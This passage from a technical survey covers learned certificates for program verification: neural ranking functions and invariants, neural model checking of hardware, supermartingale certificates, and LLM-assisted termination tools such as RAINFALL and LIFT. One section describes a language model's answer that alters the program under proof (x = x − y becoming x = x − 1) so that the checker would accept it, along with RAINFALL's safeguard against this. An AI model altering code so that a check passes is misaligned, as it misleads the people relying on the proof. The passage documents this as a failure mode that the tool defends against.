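Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 312 such programs in *Towards General Loop Invariant Generation*. Most are student homework, and 83 come from the Linux kernel and other widely used system software. Earlier tools and GPT-4 each solved less than 15 percent of them in one attempt.

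The researchers' own method, LLM-SE, works out what the memory looks like after each iteration, using symbols in place of actual addresses. In the list example, w leads to a chain that grows by one cell each time. A fine-tuned language model looks for the pattern in these descriptions and replaces the growing chain with a single expression for a list of any length. LLM-SE outperformed the earlier tools, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment is weak evidence of what current models could do on such programs without help.

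### Have the models seen the test programs?

Nearly all of these tests use public programs. LORIS's 460 programs include some from the Code2Inv collection, which researchers have used since 2018, and others from SV-COMP. Some of the solutions are also public. For example, Liu and colleagues' introduction shows the Code2Inv program that starts with x = −50 and gives its invariant. A language model may have been trained on many such solutions.

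Memorised invariants do not undermine soundness, but they make success rates a poor guide to performance on new code. Wei and colleagues ensured that the programs used to generate their training data did not overlap with the test set, but this does not rule out overlap with the models' earlier training data. Neither they nor Li and colleagues report a test on programs written after the models' training cutoff.

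A prompt can also contain the answer. Akhond and colleagues raised GPT-4o's success rate from 49 to 76 percent by showing it two similar solved problems from the same collection. In one of their examples, the test problem and the solved problem have the same starting state and loop, but the solved problem requires x = 0 at the end, while the test problem requires only x ≠ 1. Any invariant that proves x = 0 also proves x ≠ 1, so the model could copy the solved problem's invariant unchanged. Earlier researchers had also already found correct invariants for the 210 problems, so even the 49 percent is optimistic for arbitrary loops.

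Memorisation is less likely to distort comparisons that use the same underlying model. Qwen3-4B's correct answers nearly doubled after Pinto and colleagues trained it. The model had read the same public code before and after this training, so memorisation from that code cannot easily explain the gain. LORIS, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv likewise all used GPT-4.1. The evidence that better feedback and better training data help is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular success rate, such as LORIS's 93 percent.

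## Can the certificate itself be a neural network?

A ranking function only has to turn the values of a program's variables into a number that falls with every iteration, and a small neural network can do this. Several groups have therefore trained networks to act as ranking functions and invariants, then used a solver to check them over all states. The trained network is itself the certificate in this newer work, whereas Code2Inv uses its network only to write a formula.

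Training starts from scratch for each system, so it produces a proof about that system and not a verifier that works on others. The network also can't have memorised published solutions the way a language model may have.

A solver can feasibly check a neural network that serves as a certificate, unlike a large network that gives verdicts on arbitrary programs. The certificate network takes a few variables as input instead of a program's text, and the solver only has to check a claim about single steps of one known system.

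### Learning a ranking function from runs

The tool in Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert's *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021) proves that loops in Java programs terminate. One of the examples is this loop over integers:

```
while (x < y || x < z) { x = x + 1; }
```

The loop ends once x has reached both y and z, but no linear function of the three variables can serve as its ranking function. While x < y, z can be any integer, so a linear function that depends on z has no lower bound. The case x < z rules out y in the same way. That leaves multiples of −x, which have no lower bound either, because x can be as large as we like if y is larger. A function that does work is

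f(x, y, z) = max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0).

In every iteration, at least one of the two differences is positive and falls by 1, while the other term does not rise. This function is also a neural network with two neurons of the common ReLU type, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with 0.

To find such a function, the tool runs the program on random inputs and records the variables each time execution reaches the top of the loop. One recorded trace starts at (5, −3, 10) and ends at (10, −3, 10). The tool then trains the network on pairs of consecutive states. For a state s followed by s′, the loss, which training tries to minimise, is

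max(f(s′) − f(s) + δ, 0).

The loss is zero if f falls by at least δ, which is 1 in this example. Without a minimum fall, the value could go from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on forever. The network's design keeps its output from going below 0, whatever the weights. Finally, Z3 checks whether f falls by at least δ from every state in which the loop continues. If the check succeeds, the loop terminates. Otherwise, the tool reports an inconclusive result.

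With seven neurons and 1,000 traces per program, the tool proved termination for an average of 84 out of 110 programs from two existing collections. AProVE proved 98, and Ultimate, the tool family that includes UAutomizer, proved 95. The researchers also wrote 14 programs whose loop conditions contain "or" or products of variables. Their tool proved 13 of these, AProVE 3 and Ultimate 1. The older tools handle such conditions poorly, but these 14 programs don't measure how often that matters in ordinary code.

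Some failures came from the data. The loop "while (x > 0) x = −2x + 10" runs more than once only if x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so random runs provide little to learn from. Others came from the lack of an invariant. In one loop, i and j are always equal at the top of the loop, which ends when i reaches 100. A network may learn the ranking function max(100 − j, 0), which fits every trace. The solver rejects it because its value can increase after an iteration that starts with i and j unequal, even though the program never reaches such a state.

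### Systems that run forever

A chip or a controller is meant to keep running, so its specification describes what must happen along an infinite run. Engineers often write such specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL). The formula G a means that the signal a is on at every step, which is a safety property. The formula F b means that b comes on at some point. This is a liveness property, so, as with termination, no finite run can refute it. The formula a U b combines the two kinds of property by requiring that b eventually comes on and that a stays on until then.

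A standard construction turns the negation of an LTL property into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads the system's signals step by step and has some of its states marked. A run of the system violates the property exactly when the automaton can read the whole run while visiting marked states infinitely often. A ranking function rules this out, and so proves the property, if it never increases, and decreases by at least 1 whenever the automaton leaves a marked state.

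*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to be such functions for hardware designs. One example is a controller that repeatedly fills a buffer from 0 to 7 packets and empties it. The property is that the buffer is full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. A run violates this if, after some point, the buffer is never full again or never empty again. The automaton has a marked state for each case, and it can remain in the first state only while the buffer is not full.

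In that state, the network's value is the number of steps until the buffer is next full, plus one. It starts at 14 just after the buffer was full, falls to 1 when the buffer is full again, and then jumps back to 14. The jump does not invalidate the certificate, because the automaton has no transition out of this state when the buffer is full.

The training data come from simulated runs started in random states, and the loss is of the same kind as for termination. The tool then rounds the trained weights so that the network uses only integer arithmetic. The Bitwuzla solver searches for a single step in which the rounded network's value rises, or fails to fall when it should. Rounding can break a ranking function, but the solver checks the rounded version, so rounding errors cannot lead to a false proof.

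The researchers tested the method on 194 liveness tasks, made by varying the sizes of ten hardware designs. With a limit of five hours per task, it solved 180. An unnamed commercial tool solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. The first trained network usually passed the check, and only four tasks needed retraining on counterexamples. The method solved none of the ten tasks for a VGA display controller, because training got stuck before the network fitted even the sampled runs.

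### Adding an invariant

The 2024 method needs a ranking function that works in all states, including those the system never reaches, which rules out some simple proofs. An example is a 6-bit counter c that starts at 0, rises by 1 at each clock tick and returns to 0 after 63. Signal a is on while c < 60, and signal b is on when c = 60. The property is a U b, which means a must stay on until b comes on.

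The automaton for violations has three states. In "waiting", which is marked, `a` has been on and `b` off so far. When `b` comes on, the automaton moves to "satisfied", which is unmarked, and stays there. If both signals are off before `b` has come on, it moves to "violated", which is marked, and stays there. "Waiting" has to be marked because a run in which `b` never comes on also violates the property.

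The real system never reaches the "violated" state, but a function defined over all states would have to decrease forever, at every step in that state, which is impossible. So the proof needs an invariant that excludes it.

In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (2025), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues obtain the invariant and the ranking function from a single network by adding a threshold, κ. Let V(s, q) be the network's integer output when the system is in state s and the automaton is in state q. There is a separate set of weights for each automaton state. The network must meet two conditions:

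- Initiation: V(s, q₀) ≤ κ for every starting state s of the system, where q₀ is the automaton's starting state.
- Ranking: if V(s, q) ≤ κ and one step leads to (s′, q′), then V(s′, q′) ≤ V(s, q) − m(q), where m(q) is 1 if q is marked and 0 otherwise.

The invariant is the set of states whose value is at most κ. Initiation puts every starting state in this set, and the ranking condition keeps every run inside it because no step increases the value.

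Inside the invariant, V is also a ranking function: it never increases, and it decreases by at least 1 whenever the automaton leaves a marked state. A hardware design has finitely many states, so V has a lowest value, and because V is an integer, it can decrease only finitely many times before reaching that value. Every run therefore visits marked states only finitely often, so no run violates the property. The conditions don't restrict steps from states where V is above κ, because the system never reaches these states.

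For the counter, κ = 61 and the following values meet both conditions.

| Automaton state | Counter c | Value of V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | 0 to 60 | 61 − c |
| Waiting | 61 to 63 | 161 − c |
| Satisfied | Any | 0 |
| Violated | Any | 100 |

The run starts with a value of 61, which equals κ. Each tick lowers the value by 1, down to 1 at c = 60. Signal b is then on, so the next step leads to "satisfied", where the value can stay at 0 because this state is unmarked. Every "violated" state has a value above κ, as do the "waiting" states with c above 60, from which the automaton would move to "violated".

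A linear function of c could not replace the first two rows. It would have to fall by at least 1 per tick up to c = 60, so it would keep falling after that and put c = 61 and the "violated" states that follow inside the invariant. The network avoids this by combining linear functions with switches that depend on the system's state. Here it could use 61 − c everywhere and add 100 when c exceeds 60.

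### When no network fits

The 2025 tool trains with a constraint solver, Gurobi, instead of gradient descent. Gurobi searches for integer weights that satisfy both conditions on all the examples collected so far. The tool starts with no examples, and each failed check adds new ones, as in ICE.

It first tries one linear function for each automaton state. If no weights fit the examples, it adds a hidden neuron and tries again, for up to five attempts. Linear functions alone solved 48 percent of the tasks in the researchers' tests, and the full procedure solved 87 percent.

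If all attempts fail, the property remains unproved. The network may have been too small, the permitted range of weights may have been too narrow, or the property may be false. The tool cannot distinguish these cases, so it can report "holds" or "unknown" but never "fails".

A better solver may be able to handle many of the unsolved tasks. Gurobi gave no usable result on 13 percent of tasks, and only two of these failures were timeouts. The others came from crashes, numerical errors and cases where no weights in the permitted range fitted. With Z3 instead of Gurobi for the training step, the tool solved 96 percent of tasks but took about seven times as long on average.

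### Results by type of property

The 2025 tests cover 634 tasks from eleven designs, again with five hours per task. The researchers ran their tool with Gurobi and compared it with three conventional tools that had won recent hardware verification competitions. The 2024 method handles only liveness.

| Property | Tasks | 2025 network | 2024 network | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
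| Safety | 206 | 190 | – | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 172 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | – | 154 | 129 | 96 |

Across all three types, the new tool solved 554 tasks and nuXmv solved 540, so its main advantage is speed. It was faster than the best competing tool on 66 percent of liveness tasks, and at least 100 times faster on 29 percent. With seven seconds per task, it solved as many liveness tasks as nuXmv did with five hours. It was at least 100 times faster on 43 percent of the combined-property tasks, and it was the only tool to solve 18 percent of them within the time limit.

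It had no such advantage on pure safety properties, for which developers have been improving the conventional tools for decades. On 80 percent of these tasks, all the tools finished within a second. The network failed to solve 16 safety tasks, all from one design, a timing generator for a data bus. The three conventional tools solved every task from that design.

The new training method solved all ten liveness tasks for the VGA controller, but it did worse than the 2024 method on a load-store design, where it solved none of the 16 tasks and the 2024 method solved 15.

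The 2024 method's lead over nuXmv also depended on the test conditions. On the original 194 liveness tasks, it solved 180 and nuXmv solved 117. When the researchers repeated the comparison in 2025 with a newer version of nuXmv and a different machine, both solved 172, while the 2025 method solved 178.

The large speed-ups are likely because many of the designs contain counters. A tool that explores the system's behaviour step by step has more steps to explore as the counter grows, while a certificate such as 61 − c only needs a different constant. The 2024 results fit this explanation. On a serial transmitter whose large data register involves no arithmetic, the conventional tools finished in under a second and the network took minutes. The 634 tasks are variants of eleven textbook designs, so a method that suits counters can outperform other tools on many tasks using the same idea. Giacobbe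 and colleagues leave industrial-scale designs to future work.

### What keeps the check feasible

These proofs depend on very small networks. The basic obstacle, according to a reference in *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), is that deciding whether some permitted input leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete, even for the simplest networks. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

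Checking the network is difficult because each neuron has several modes. The 2024 network has 13 hidden neurons, each of which can output zero, a linear function of its inputs or a fixed maximum. That gives up to 3^13, or about 1.6 million, combinations for a single state, and the check involves the network's values in two consecutive states. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the number triples with every added neuron. Training was already faster than checking on 97 percent of the 2024 tasks, and at least ten times faster on 46 percent. Using a larger network, a common remedy in machine learning, would therefore make checking even slower.

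Networks made of linear pieces translate into formulas that SMT solvers can decide. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert point out that there is no comparably efficient and complete procedure for smooth neurons, such as sigmoids. Integer weights help when verifying hardware, because the solver can then treat both the network and the circuit as arithmetic on fixed-length numbers.

The 2025 method also cannot handle procedure calls, dynamic data structures, or arrays of variable length, all of which are common in software. A network with a fixed number of inputs has no obvious way to read a linked list of arbitrary length.

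Some researchers make verification easier by giving up a proof that covers all states in advance. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a certificate while the system runs, over a limited number of future steps, and tests it on a simulated satellite rendezvous. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes work that replaces the solver's check with a statistical guarantee based on the training samples.

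### Programs that make random choices

Some programs draw random numbers, and their assertions may fail with a small probability. A certificate can prove an upper limit on this probability. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) train networks to do this in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*. In one of their programs, x starts at 10 and a loop runs while x ≥ 0. Each iteration either subtracts 2 from x or adds 1, with equal probability, and the assertion is that x never exceeds 100.

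The certificate is a function V of the program's state that meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state where the assertion fails.
- In every other state, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.

Such a function is called a supermartingale, and V(s) is an upper bound on the probability that a run from s ever violates the assertion. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With zero steps, the probability is 1 in a failing state and 0 elsewhere, so the first two conditions establish the bound. Now suppose V is an upper bound for t steps. From a state that isn't failing, the probability of failing within t + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of failing within t steps. This is at most the expected value of V after one step, which is at most V(s) by the third condition. Since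 the bound holds for every number of steps, it also holds for the probability of ever failing.

The network's design guarantees the first condition. Training penalises violations of the last two, as well as high values of V at the start. The tool can estimate the expected value in the third condition by sampling next states. Sampling errors do not affect soundness, because Z3 checks the final network against an exact formula for the expected value.

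For the program above, a network with three neurons gave a proven upper bound of about 2.7 percent on the probability of failure. The best linear certificate gave 9.9 percent. Both bounds are correct but very loose. The function V(x) = φ^(x − 100), where φ is the golden ratio (about 1.618), also meets all three conditions, and at x = 10 it is less than 10^−18. Three neurons can only roughly approximate such a steep curve, so a sound certificate may still greatly overstate the probability of failure.

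Abate and colleagues tested 17 programs. Four of them had no linear certificate, and the networks gave limits of 4 to 12 percent. On six others, the networks gave clearly better limits than the linear method. For a robot moving beside a cliff, the linear method limited the probability of falling to 45 percent, and the network limited it to under 6 percent. On the seven simplest programs, the linear method did slightly better. It also took less than half a second per program, while the networks took from about six seconds to more than four minutes.

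The researchers compared their networks only with linear certificates, and other methods have improved since. In *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026) use polynomial certificates and relax the requirement that the certificate never be negative. On 170 probabilistic programs, this raised the share they could verify by 20 to 23.5 percentage points. So it is unclear how much networks still add to the best symbolic methods.

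A supermartingale also depends on the probabilities in the model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back the same distance with probability 1/4. Its distance from the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that it will arrive with probability 1. If the real floor has a slope that the model leaves out, the robot may slip back more than half the time on that slope, and the proof no longer applies.

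Their monitor checks for this by placing imaginary bets that the certificate's value will fall by less than it should. While the certificate is valid, the bets cannot make money on average, and the initial stake has at most a 1 percent chance of ever growing a hundredfold. Sounding the alarm only at that point therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 percent. The monitor may need many steps to gather enough evidence, so the robot can already be in trouble when the alarm sounds.

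## What have language models achieved in proving termination?

A language model can write a ranking function as an ordinary formula, which a checker then tests like any other certificate. Loopy, a 2024 tool by Kamath and colleagues, worked this way. Newer systems prompt the model for more complex ranking functions, because some very short loops have no simple one.

### When one simple quantity is not enough

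Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give the example of this loop, in which x and y can start as any integers:

```
while (x > 0) { x = x - y; y = y + 1; }
```

If y starts negative, x grows at first. But y rises by 1 in every iteration, and once y is positive, x falls every time until the loop ends.

No linear function f = ax + by + c can prove this. One iteration lowers f by ay − b, which has to be positive for every integer y. If a is not 0, some y makes ay − b negative, so a must be 0 and b must be negative. But then f = by + c has no lower bound, because y can be as large as we like while x is still positive.

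A multiphase ranking function handles such loops with a list of quantities that fall one after another. In every iteration, one quantity is active, meaning it is at least 0 at the start and lower at the end. All quantities earlier in the list must be negative before and after the iteration, so they can't become active again. Each quantity can fall only finitely many times before it is negative, and the list is finite, so the loop ends. For the example, (−y, x) is a two-phase ranking function in which −y is active while y ≤ 0 and x is active after that.

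A lexicographic ranking function is also a list, but all its quantities must be at least 0 at the start of every iteration. The first quantity that changes must fall, but the later ones may rise. A countdown in minutes and seconds works like this, since the seconds jump from 0 to 59 whenever the minutes drop by one. For the example, (max(1 − y, 0), x) is a lexicographic ranking function.

A single nonlinear formula can also work. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) gives a quadratic one for a similar loop, in which y falls and the program adds it to x. For the loop above, the formula becomes 2x + (1 − y)², which falls by 1 in every iteration. The table shows a run that starts at x = 3 and y = −2.

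| (x, y) | Two-phase: (−y, x) | Lexicographic: (max(1 − y, 0), x) | 2x + (1 − y)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, −2) | (2, 3) | (3, 3) | 15 |
| (5, −1) | (1, 5) | (2, 5) | 14 |
| (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (1, 6) | 13 |
| (6, 1) | (−1, 6) | (0, 6) | 12 |
| (5, 2) | (−2, 5) | (0, 5) | 11 |
| (3, 3) | (−3, 3) | (0, 3) | 10 |
| (0, 4), loop ends | (−4, 0) | (0, 0) | 9 |

Many conventional tools start from a template such as ax + by + c and have a solver find the coefficients. If no function of that shape works, the tool has to try another template, and richer templates make the solver's task harder. A language model can read the program and suggest a shape and its coefficients together.

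### How RAINFALL turns termination into assertions

Li and colleagues' tool, RAINFALL, marks four gaps in a C program and prompts a language model to fill them. The first gap, before the loop, is for extra variables that hold the old and new values of the ranking function. The second, at the start of the loop body, is for saving the old values. The last two, at the end of the body, are for computing the new values and for assertions that compare them with the old ones. The prompt also explains both kinds of list and includes solved examples that are not in the test set. For the loop above, a correct answer looks like this in simplified form:

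```
new1 = -y; new2 = x;
while (x > 0) {
  old1 = new1; old2 = new2;
  x = x - y; y = y + 1;
  new1 = -y; new2 = x;
  assert (old1 >= 0 && old1 > new1) ||
         (old1 < 0 && new1 < 0 && old2 >= 0 && old2 > new2);
  assert new2 >= 0 || !(x > 0);
}
```

The first assertion is the two-phase condition, and the second requires the loop to stop once the last quantity is negative. If both assertions hold in every iteration of every run, the loop terminates. RAINFALL uses UAutomizer to check them as an ordinary safety property.

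UAutomizer checks the program the model returns, which may differ from the original. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an answer that replaces x = x − y with x = x − 1. With that change, x alone is a valid ranking function, so UAutomizer would prove termination only for the altered program. RAINFALL therefore first removes the model's additions and compares the syntax of what remains with that of the original. It also rejects additions that would change the program's own variables, although no model made this mistake in the experiments.

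RAINFALL next checks for missing assertions. In the paper's example, the model proposes (−y, x) but leaves out the requirement that x decrease in the second phase. The remaining assertions are true, but they don't prove termination, because they would also be true of a program that adds y to x whenever y is positive, and that program can run forever. RAINFALL compares the assertions with fixed patterns for single, multiphase and lexicographic ranking functions, and rejects any that are incomplete.

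UAutomizer then checks whether the assertions are true. For example, it rejects (−y, x − 2) because both quantities are −1 when x = 1 and y = 1, so neither is active. The idea behind this guess is right, since x − 2 never falls below −1 while the loop runs, but RAINFALL requires a lower limit of 0. Given the counterexample, the model changes x − 2 to x, and the proof succeeds.

On one set of 170 programs, RAINFALL caught three altered programs, 16 incomplete sets of assertions and five false assertions. The first two kinds of error are more dangerous because UAutomizer could have accepted those answers. After each failure, RAINFALL shows the model its rejected program and a specific error message, such as the altered line or a counterexample. If five corrections fail, it answers "unknown".

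### Results

Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on two collections of C programs, one from the developers of FreqTerm, an older tool, and one from the developers of Loopy. Each tool had 30 minutes per program. RAINFALL, Loopy and LIFT, a tool that proposes limits on the number of iterations, all used the same inexpensive language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Tool | FreqTerm's set (170) | Loopy's set (188) | Total (358) | Average time per success |
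| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAINFALL | 161 | 172 | 333 | 57 s |
| Loopy | 150 | 164 | 314 | 201 s |
| PROTON 2.1 | 148 | 163 | 311 | 139 s |
| UAutomizer | 116 | 167 | 283 | 8 s |
| AProVE | 123 | 159 | 282 | 21 s |
| LIFT | 140 | – | – | 129 s |

RAINFALL and PROTON together solved 346 programs. PROTON 2.1 uses a version of Llama with one billion parameters, which failed even on trivial programs before fine-tuning. On its own, the fine-tuned model solved only 15 of the 358 programs. PROTON could solve all 15 without it, so the model did not improve PROTON's results on the 358.

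RAINFALL did about as well with some other models. On FreqTerm's set, it solved 163 programs with GPT-5.5 and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7. With Qwen-Plus 3.6 it solved only 138, fewer than Loopy or PROTON.

The researchers also measured how much the error messages helped, which the tests of the invariant tool LORIS did not do. On FreqTerm's set, the model solved 145 programs at the first attempt. When RAINFALL reported only that an answer was wrong, further attempts raised the total to 155. With detailed error messages, the total reached 161, so more of the improvement came from trying again than from the explanations.

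A simpler version of RAINFALL asks the model only for the type of ranking function and its formulas, then writes the code and assertions itself. It solved 326 programs, seven fewer than the full version, but solved more on the first attempt (312 against 302). Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen these ranking functions in training. The simpler design is attractive for soundness because the model never edits the program and can't leave out an assertion.

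RAINFALL failed to solve nine programs in FreqTerm's set. In at least three of these cases, the model's ranking functions were correct, but the checker, UAutomizer, needed more than the 60 seconds allowed for each check.

### What the comparison leaves out

The test set contains only programs that terminate, so it cannot expose a wrong "terminates" verdict. A tool that gave this answer to every program would score 358 out of 358. This matters for PROTON, whose 2024 version used an unsound termination check. PROTON 2.1 builds on an earlier version, so some of its 311 verdicts may not be proofs. The 13 verdicts it adds to RAINFALL's total may not be proofs either.

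Such a test set would not reveal mistakes in RAINFALL either, and the published description seems to contain one. In C, a "continue" statement skips the rest of an iteration. RAINFALL replaces it with a jump to a label at the end of the loop body, and Li and colleagues write that the assertions go before this label. Taken literally, an iteration that makes the jump would skip the assertions. Consider this loop:

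```
while (x > 0) { if (y > 0) continue; x = x - 1; }
```

It runs forever if x and y both start positive. But the assertions for the ranking function x would be checked only in iterations where y ≤ 0. x does fall in those iterations, so the assertions would all pass. Placing the new values and the assertions after the label would fix this. The tool may already do this, since there would otherwise be little reason to replace "continue".

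RAINFALL also handles only programs with a single loop. This restriction does not weaken its proofs, but it excludes the nested loops that PROTON, UAutomizer and AProVE are tested on in SV-COMP, so RAINFALL's lead over PROTON is not evidence that it would win the competition. Li and colleagues also kept the duplicates when a program appeared in both collections, so there are fewer than 358 distinct programs.

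Finally, RAINFALL's proofs treat integers as unlimited in size. In C, an "int" usually has 32 bits. If the example loop starts with x = 2,147,483,647 and y = −1, the first subtraction exceeds the largest possible value, and the C standard does not define what happens next. Overflow can make a terminating loop run forever. For example, "while (x <= n) x = x + 1" always ends for mathematical integers, but it never ends if n is the largest possible value and x wraps around to a negative number. RAINFALL's guarantee therefore holds only for programs without overflow, and someone has to prove the absence of overflow separately. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists the absence of overflow as a separate property in the competition. The assumption of unlimited integers is common in termination research, so it probably has little effect on the comparison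 between tools.

### Limiting the number of iterations

In *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gong, Huang and He describe LIFT. LIFT uses a language model to propose an upper limit on the number of times a loop can run, based on the starting values of the variables. A formal checker then tests the limit. If the limit is too low or too hard to check, LIFT analyses the failure and gives the model feedback. LIFT reports termination only when the check succeeds.

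A limit is easier to guess than a ranking function because it can be generous. In the run shown above, the loop takes six iterations, and a limit of 15 or 1,000 would also prove that it ends. The checker may have more work to do, however. A natural way to test a limit is to add a counter k and assert that it never exceeds the limit. To prove this for the example with the limit 2x₀ + (1 − y₀)², where x₀ and y₀ are the starting values, the checker could use the invariant

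2x + (1 − y)² + k = 2x₀ + (1 − y₀)².

This invariant contains the quadratic ranking function, which the checker would have to find for itself.

LIFT proved termination for 152 of 171 programs. Li and colleagues removed one non-terminating program from this collection to get FreqTerm's set of 170. When they ran LIFT on that set, it solved 140. They chose the model themselves and allowed six model calls per program, which may explain the lower number. RAINFALL's lead over LIFT on this set is therefore between nine and 21 programs.

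LIFT uses limits because a small error can make a ranking function useless. RAINFALL's results suggest that models can now find precise ranking functions often enough, at least with several attempts. Li and colleagues also argue that ranking functions are exact and therefore more useful for estimating a program's running time. But a ranking function can overestimate too, as the quadratic one does when it starts at 15 for a loop that takes six iterations. The approaches also succeed on different programs. LIFT and Loopy together solved eight of the nine programs in FreqTerm's set that RAINFALL did not.

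### Proofs about inner loops

Medley and Manolios rely more on a conventional analysis. They use ACL2s, a theorem prover whose programs repeat steps through functions that call themselves. ACL2s accepts a definition only after proving that the function terminates, because a definition such as f(x) = f(x) + 1 would otherwise allow a proof that 0 = 1. The termination proof requires a measure, a ranking function for successive calls.

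ACL2s has a built-in analysis that breaks a function into separate loops. In one example, a function takes two natural numbers, x and y. If 0 < x < y, it calls itself with 3x and 2y. If x > y, it calls itself with x and y + 1, and otherwise it stops. When x > y, adding 1 to y can make them equal but can't make y greater, so the second kind of call never leads back to the first. ACL2s therefore treats the two kinds as separate loops. It proves that the second loop ends but cannot prove that the first does.

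A language model can help at this point. For the first loop, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b found the measure 3y/x, rounded down and set to 0 once the loop stops. If x and y start at 4 and 10, they become 12 and 20, then 36 and 40, then 108 and 80, and the measure goes from 7 to 5 to 3 to 0. The model solved this loop in only two of 20 attempts.

In the combined system, ACL2s finds a loop it cannot handle and passes it to the model. Once the model finds a measure that ACL2s can verify, ACL2s uses it as a hint and analyses the whole function again. This repeats until the proof is complete or the model fails. The system solved 39 percent more problems than the model alone and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis. A bad hint cannot produce a false proof, because ACL2s must still prove every step.

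These figures come from artificial problems that suit the method. The researchers created new problems from 42 existing functions to avoid any that the model might have seen in training. Each new function contains two old ones and a switch that selects which one runs. The sum of the two old measures is a valid measure for the new function, and the built-in analysis separates the two parts automatically. The model often failed to combine the measures even when it could solve each part alone, and explaining the method in the prompt made little difference. The combined system may gain less on ordinary programs because their parts are less cleanly separated.

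Medley and Manolios also tested nine kinds of feedback. Both of their models did best when given only their latest measure and the error it caused. Including the full history of earlier attempts made the results worse. In one failed attempt, gpt-oss-120b kept trying the same formula with a constant of 3121, then 3122, then 3123, until it ran out of space for its reasoning.

### How termination differs from invariants

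Language models seem to have helped more with termination than with invariants. RAINFALL uses UAutomizer as its checker and solved 50 more programs than UAutomizer alone. Tools that supply UAutomizer with invariants have shown much smaller gains, partly because researchers often tested them on programs that UAutomizer could already solve. But 45 of RAINFALL's 50 extra programs came from FreqTerm's set, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the choice of programs.

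One likely reason is that a ranking function simplifies the verifier's task more than an invariant does. In *Quokka*, the model supplies a condition at one place in the program, and the verifier still has to prove an assertion. With a ranking function, the verifier checks single iterations instead of reasoning about infinite runs. RAINFALL proved termination for four programs in FreqTerm's set on which four conventional tools, including UAutomizer and AProVE, had failed. One of its proofs used the three-phase function (z + 1, y, x + 1). Another needed only a linear function, N − x + 4 − 4z, so conventional tools can fail even when a simple formula is enough.

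As with neural ranking functions, the checker often also needs an invariant, because the ranking function only has to decrease in states the program can reach. Loopy prompts the model for the invariant, while RAINFALL relies on UAutomizer to find it. *Efficient Ranking Function-Based Termination Analysis with Bi-Directional Feedback* (2024) proposes searching for the ranking function and the invariant together. If a ranking function fails in a state the program never reaches, the search looks for an invariant that excludes that state.

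### Proving that a program runs forever

None of these methods can prove that a program runs forever. If a model finds no valid ranking function, the loop may be endless, or the model may have missed the right formula. A proof of non-termination has to show that an infinite run exists, so it needs a different certificate from a ranking function, which has to cover every run. One such certificate is a recurrent set, a set of states that the program can enter and never has to leave.

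PROTON looks for the simplest case, a single state that repeats. Metta and colleagues give this example, in which i can start as any integer:

```
while (i < 10) { if (i != 3) i = i + 1; }
```

If i starts at 3 or below, it eventually reaches 3 and stays there. PROTON adds code that saves the program's state in an arbitrary iteration and asserts that this state never occurs again. A failed assertion proves that the program can run forever, because a program that returns to exactly the same state can keep repeating the same steps. PROTON searches up to 1,000 iterations, so it misses a program whose first repeated state comes after about four billion iterations. It also cannot find a proof this way for a loop that keeps adding 2 to an even number, because no state ever repeats.

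Language models could also propose witnesses of non-termination. In a preliminary experiment by Medley and Manolios, GPT-5 produced one for a problem that no entrant in the 2025 Termination Competition had solved. In SV-COMP 2026, a separate contest, tools could submit witnesses for both termination and non-termination, but Beyer and Strejček report that the organisers supported termination witnesses only on a trial basis.

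## Can the verification procedure itself be learned and proved sound?

Unlike an invariant or a ranking function, a rule inside an analyser applies to every program, so one wrong rule can repeatedly cause false "holds" verdicts. Bielik, Raychev and Vechev's 2016 work on JavaScript shows the extent to which such rules can be learned from examples alone.

### Learning rules from failing programs

One of their two analyses works out which object the JavaScript keyword "this" refers to inside a function, which depends on how the program calls the function. For example, the built-in function "filter" applies a test to each element of a list. Inside the test, "this" normally refers to the program's global object, but if the programmer passes "filter" a second argument, "this" refers to that argument instead. Other built-in functions have their own exceptions. Bielik and colleagues report that hand-written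 analysers, including Facebook's Flow, covered these cases only partly or not at all.

The researchers collected training examples by running programs from JavaScript's official conformance tests and recording what "this" referred to. Their learner then built a decision tree. Each branching point checks a property of the program's syntax, and each leaf is a short instruction for finding the answer, such as moving to a neighbouring expression. If no check separates examples that need different answers, the leaf returns "any object", which is imprecise but includes the correct answer. The tree is therefore sound on all its training examples.

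A tree can still fit the examples by accident, so the method includes an oracle that edits the training programs to search for ones on which the current tree fails. Some edits, such as adding unused code or renaming variables, should leave the answer unchanged, so a different answer exposes a bad rule. Others, such as changing a constant or adding an argument, may produce behaviour that no training program has. The oracle concentrates on the parts of a program that the tree reads. It found even the difficult counterexamples after about 130 programs on average, orders of magnitude fewer than random editing needed.

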